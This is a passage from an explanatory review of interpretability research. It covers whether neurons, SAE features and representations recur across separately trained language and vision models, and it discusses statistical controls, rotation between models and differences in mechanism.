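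Enough prompts are necessary too, and He and colleagues prove how many a test needs at minimum. If a test may wrongly accept a false claim with probability α, then

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

D measures how much one trial helps to distinguish the model from the most similar model for which the claim is false. If the claim is that a particular set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs, and α is 5%, a true rate of 99% gives a D of 0.071 and a minimum of about 42 trials. A true rate of 92% gives a D of only 0.0024 and a minimum of about 1,260 trials. A study with 100 prompts per model can therefore settle clear cases but not those near the threshold. When He and colleagues simply estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they accepted false claims near the threshold 38% of the time.

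## Recurring neurons, features and representations

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks. Checking every neuron in one copy of the model against every neuron in another takes about 1.36 billion comparisons, so researchers can't work out each neuron's role by hand the way they did for the name mover heads. They need an automatic test of whether two neurons are the same, usually whether both are active on the same text.

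### Pairing neurons by their activity

Researchers run two models, A and B, on the same text and record every neuron's activity at every token. For each neuron in A, they calculate its correlation with every neuron in B and keep the highest.

With thousands of candidates, some neuron in B will correlate fairly well with almost anything, so the researchers also need a baseline. They multiply the activity of B's neurons by a random matrix, which gives new units that are each a random mixture of the old ones. The mixtures carry much the same information, but none of them is one of B's neurons. The score is then

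excess correlation = highest correlation with a neuron in B − highest correlation with a mixture

Here are invented correlations for three neurons in each model:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Best mixture | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| A2 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| A3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, only A1 has a counterpart in B, though A2 would also have one at 0.4. A3 correlates moderately with B1, but a random mixture reaches more than half that correlation, so most of it isn't evidence that B has a neuron like A3.

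A2 and A3 also have the same best match, B1. Some studies allow this, while others require each unit to have its own partner and choose the pairing with the highest total. Here that pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which totals 1.78 but gives A3 a much worse match.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of test in 2024 to identify "universal neurons", which have similar activity in separately trained copies of GPT-2. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training. They took five copies of GPT-2 small, ran them on 5 million tokens of text, and compared one copy with each of the other four. These are the average shares of neurons that passed:

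| Cutoff for excess correlation | 25% of training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

At the main cutoff of 0.5, about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons had a counterpart in another copy by the last checkpoint. The share with counterparts in all four other copies is at most this average and probably lower. Each increase of 0.1 in the cutoff roughly halves the share, so there is no natural boundary between universal neurons and the rest.

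Most of these neurons had formed by the first checkpoint, but that was already a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when they first appeared. They were fairly stable afterwards, with over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still universal at a later one. This figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower around layers 3 to 5. Bali and colleagues found a similar dip in the middle layers for attention heads.

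Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' output to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect. But they describe removing all of them, about 94% of the total. Since GPT-2 small needs its later MLP blocks for IOI, it is hard to believe that it could lose that many neurons and barely change. The comparison probably used a smaller control group. Without knowing the size of that group, we can't tell how much more a universal neuron matters than an ordinary one.

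### Features that change with the autoencoder

Two models may share many concepts even if few of their neurons match. If the superposition hypothesis is right, both could represent "this sum ends in 5" but spread it over different neurons. Researchers have therefore also compared the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. Nandan and colleagues cite a study by Lan and colleagues that found significant alignment between the SAE features of different language models.

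That result needs a control in which the two models are known to be the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide one in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the SAE's random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, at several layers and with two datasets. An older SAE design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on activity, was more stable across seeds than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

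The unmatched 70% can't reflect a difference between models, because there was only one model. One likely cause is that a large SAE can divide the same activity in many ways that work about equally well. One run might learn separate features for European capitals and other capitals, and another might separate capitals at the start of a sentence from capitals elsewhere. Both sets cover all capitals, but no feature in one matches a feature in the other.

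Comparisons between models have to account for this. Suppose SAEs for two different models share 25% of their features, and two SAEs for a single model share only 30%. The 25% would not be strong evidence against universality, because the models would be almost as similar as this tool could show. A fair comparison needs a baseline for chance and a ceiling, and researchers can measure the ceiling by using the tool twice on the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses. Researchers train transcoders in a similar way, so a feature in one attribution graph may not appear in a graph made with a second transcoder.

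Smaller SAEs can be much more stable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, repeated the seed test on an SAE with only 15 features, which sorts the sentences in a model's written reasoning into broad types. On average, 93.3% of the features (14 out of 15) matched across five seeds. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the stability to the small number of features, which fits Paulo and Belrose's observation that smaller SAEs share more of their features across seeds. However, this SAE also used a different model and averaged activity over whole sentences, so its size may not fully explain the stability. Fifteen features can distinguish types of reasoning step, but they are too few to separate "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" from the other entries in an addition table.

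### The same features in rotated coordinates

A comparison can also fail because two models use different coordinates. The residual stream is a list of numbers, but no single number has to mean anything. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, the model's outputs stay the same, apart from a complication with normalization. In two dimensions, for example, model A might represent Dallas as (3, 0) and Paris as (0, 2), while model B represents them as (0, 3) and (−2, 0). A tool that finds Dallas in A by reading the first number would fail in B, even though the models differ only by a quarter turn.

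An MLP block applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the block computes. Rotation therefore can't explain why so few of GPT-2's neurons recur.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes that models with the same design but different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one copy of Pythia-70m and applied it to eight other copies. The test measured how well the SAE reconstructed their activity:

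explained variance = 1 − ( squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of always predicting the average )

McCann then ran each pair of copies on the same text, found the rotation that brought their activity closest together, and repeated the test on the rotated activity. The ranges cover different points in the network:

| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
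| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

Without the rotation, the SAE usually did worse than a constant guess. The rotations were as large as expected for random rotations.

The near-perfect score in the top row is weak evidence that the features match. In a smaller model McCann also studied, the SAE reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activity. Rotated activity from other copies scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. A rotation could therefore restore the score by lining up the directions in which the activity varies most, even if the individual features don't match.

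The other two rows show direct tests of features, and the results are mixed. The rotation clearly helps, but even at the best point in Pythia-70m, about half of the features still had a correlation below 0.5. The remaining difference therefore seems large, although McCann describes it as a small residual. The two copies seem to share a good deal of structure without having the same features.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each copy had its own SAE, the vectors that features write to the stream matched closely across copies without any correction, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If one copy's stream were a random rotation of the other's, these vectors should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions would typically be below 0.2. McCann attributes the result to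 the part of the SAE that writes features agreeing across copies while the part that reads them doesn't, but it is unclear how a rotation of the whole stream could affect only one part. The SAEs may have started from similar random weights and kept some of that similarity, which would be another case of the SAE affecting the match.

The proposal predicts that tools working on a model's activity, such as SAEs and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour), will carry over to another copy after a rotation. Tools that depend on particular weights or components, such as ablation, should carry over less well. The evidence on steering vectors shows that they carry over poorly without the rotation, but does not show that the rotation fixes this. Vectors from one copy of Pythia-70m disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much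 as that copy's own.

The models are also very small. Pythia-70m has about 70 million parameters, and the other model has 104,448 and only checks sequences of brackets. McCann leaves models with more than 10 billion parameters for future work. A pure rotation also requires two streams of the same width, so it can't directly compare models of different sizes.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

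Researchers can also compare models without pairing their units, by checking which inputs each model represents as similar. If two models both represent "cat" as close to "dog" and far from "lorry", their representations are alike in this respect, even if they use different coordinates. This also works for models of different widths, and even for a language model and a vision model, if the captions given to one match the pictures given to the other.

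*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that representations become more alike as models get larger and better. Huh and colleagues (2024) reported that as language models improve, their representations become more similar to those of vision models. They hypothesized that models are converging on one shared representation, and named this the Platonic representation hypothesis after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The models may converge because they all learn from data with the same underlying structure.

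Critics have raised three objections. According to Simon and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Wider and deeper models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned. For instance, if a study reports the best match between any two layers, it chooses from 144 pairs of layers when comparing two 12-layer models and 2,304 when comparing two 48-layer models, so the deeper models have more chances at a high score. After correcting for such effects, Gröger and colleagues found mainly local agreement. For example, "cat" may be among the nearest neighbours of "dog" in both models, while the distance between animals and vehicles differs.

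The other two objections date from 2025. Kumar and colleagues argued that models can behave alike and still have very different representations. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that representations of different kinds of data, such as text and images, align only when the data share enough information. A caption that reads "a dog" leaves out the breed, the lighting and the background, so a language model cannot learn most of what a vision model represents about the picture.

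The objections do not refute the narrower claim that capable models trained on related data agree on many local similarities. The claim that all models approach a single representation as they grow has much less support.

### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a representation recur across models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They showed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 vision models and recorded the activity in each model's second-to-last layer. For each model, they calculated how similar this activity was for every pair of photographs, then summarised the similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might give high scores to photographs of food, for example, and another to photographs of red things.

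To compare two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one. Forcing each dimension to have its own partner matters, because with free choice, 43% of dimensions were nobody's best match while others were chosen repeatedly. They measured the similarity s of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1. They then shuffled one model's photographs 1,000 times, paired the dimensions again each time, and took a level a that only 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

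corrected score = ( s − a ) / ( 1 − a ), or 0 if s is below a

If s is 0.6 and a is 0.1, the corrected score is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score across the other 161 models.

Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The study measured a ceiling by summarising the same model's similarities several times from different random starts, which gave a median score of 0.84. The most universal dimensions therefore reached 64% of the ceiling. Retraining the vision model itself would probably lower the ceiling.

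Three controls help rule out matches created by the method itself. Random noise scored 0.03, slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches pass the correction. Untrained networks and the raw pixels of the photographs also scored near the bottom. So neither the images alone nor the design of the networks accounts for the shared dimensions, and training must contribute.

People found the universal dimensions much easier to understand. Volunteers looked at the top photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and said what the photographs had in common. They saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal, 80% of which involved a recognisable kind of object or concept. On average, the model-specific dimensions accounted for as much of a model's similarity structure as the universal ones did. If language models are similar, researchers who study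 only the features they can describe will overestimate how much of a model recurs.

Universality was not reliably related to a model's size or its accuracy at recognising objects. This counts against the idea that larger models always agree more, although Mahner and colleagues studied single dimensions in vision models, while Huh and colleagues compared whole representations. The training task mattered more in one group of networks with the same design and training images. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture.

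Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted both activity in macaque visual cortex and people's judgements of which objects are alike. Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains and models both reflect the structure of the visual world. But they acknowledge that most of their models were built for tasks people find useful and that the photographs show everyday objects, so some of the agreement may come from human choices.

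### The same representation by different steps

Even a perfect match between features would not show that two models share a mechanism. For example, a model that looks up last digits in a table and one that adds angles on a clock face could both have a feature for "the sum ends in 5" that is active on exactly the same sums. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to trace what activates each feature and test whether the model's answer depends on that feature.

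McCann's bracket-checking models had similar activity but seemed to differ in mechanism. The five copies had the same input and output weights but different random seeds for the rest. After McCann aligned the other four with the first as closely as possible, three gave almost the same outputs as the first, and rotated activity from all four passed the reconstruction test. McCann then removed ten components from each copy, one at a time. The resulting damage in the other four correlated with the damage in the first at only 0.52 to 0.69. These figures are imprecise because they are based on just ten components, but they suggest that a component the first copy depends on may matter much less in another.

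Measuring the effect of each component on many predictions gets closer to comparing mechanisms. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, estimated how small changes to each attention head's weights would affect the prediction of individual tokens. They did this for four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks. When they mapped tokens by these effects, each kind of token, such as numbers or repeated text, tended to appear in the same part of the map for all four seeds. This is evidence that the four models divide work among their heads in a similar way, but it doesn't show that the heads do that work by the same steps.
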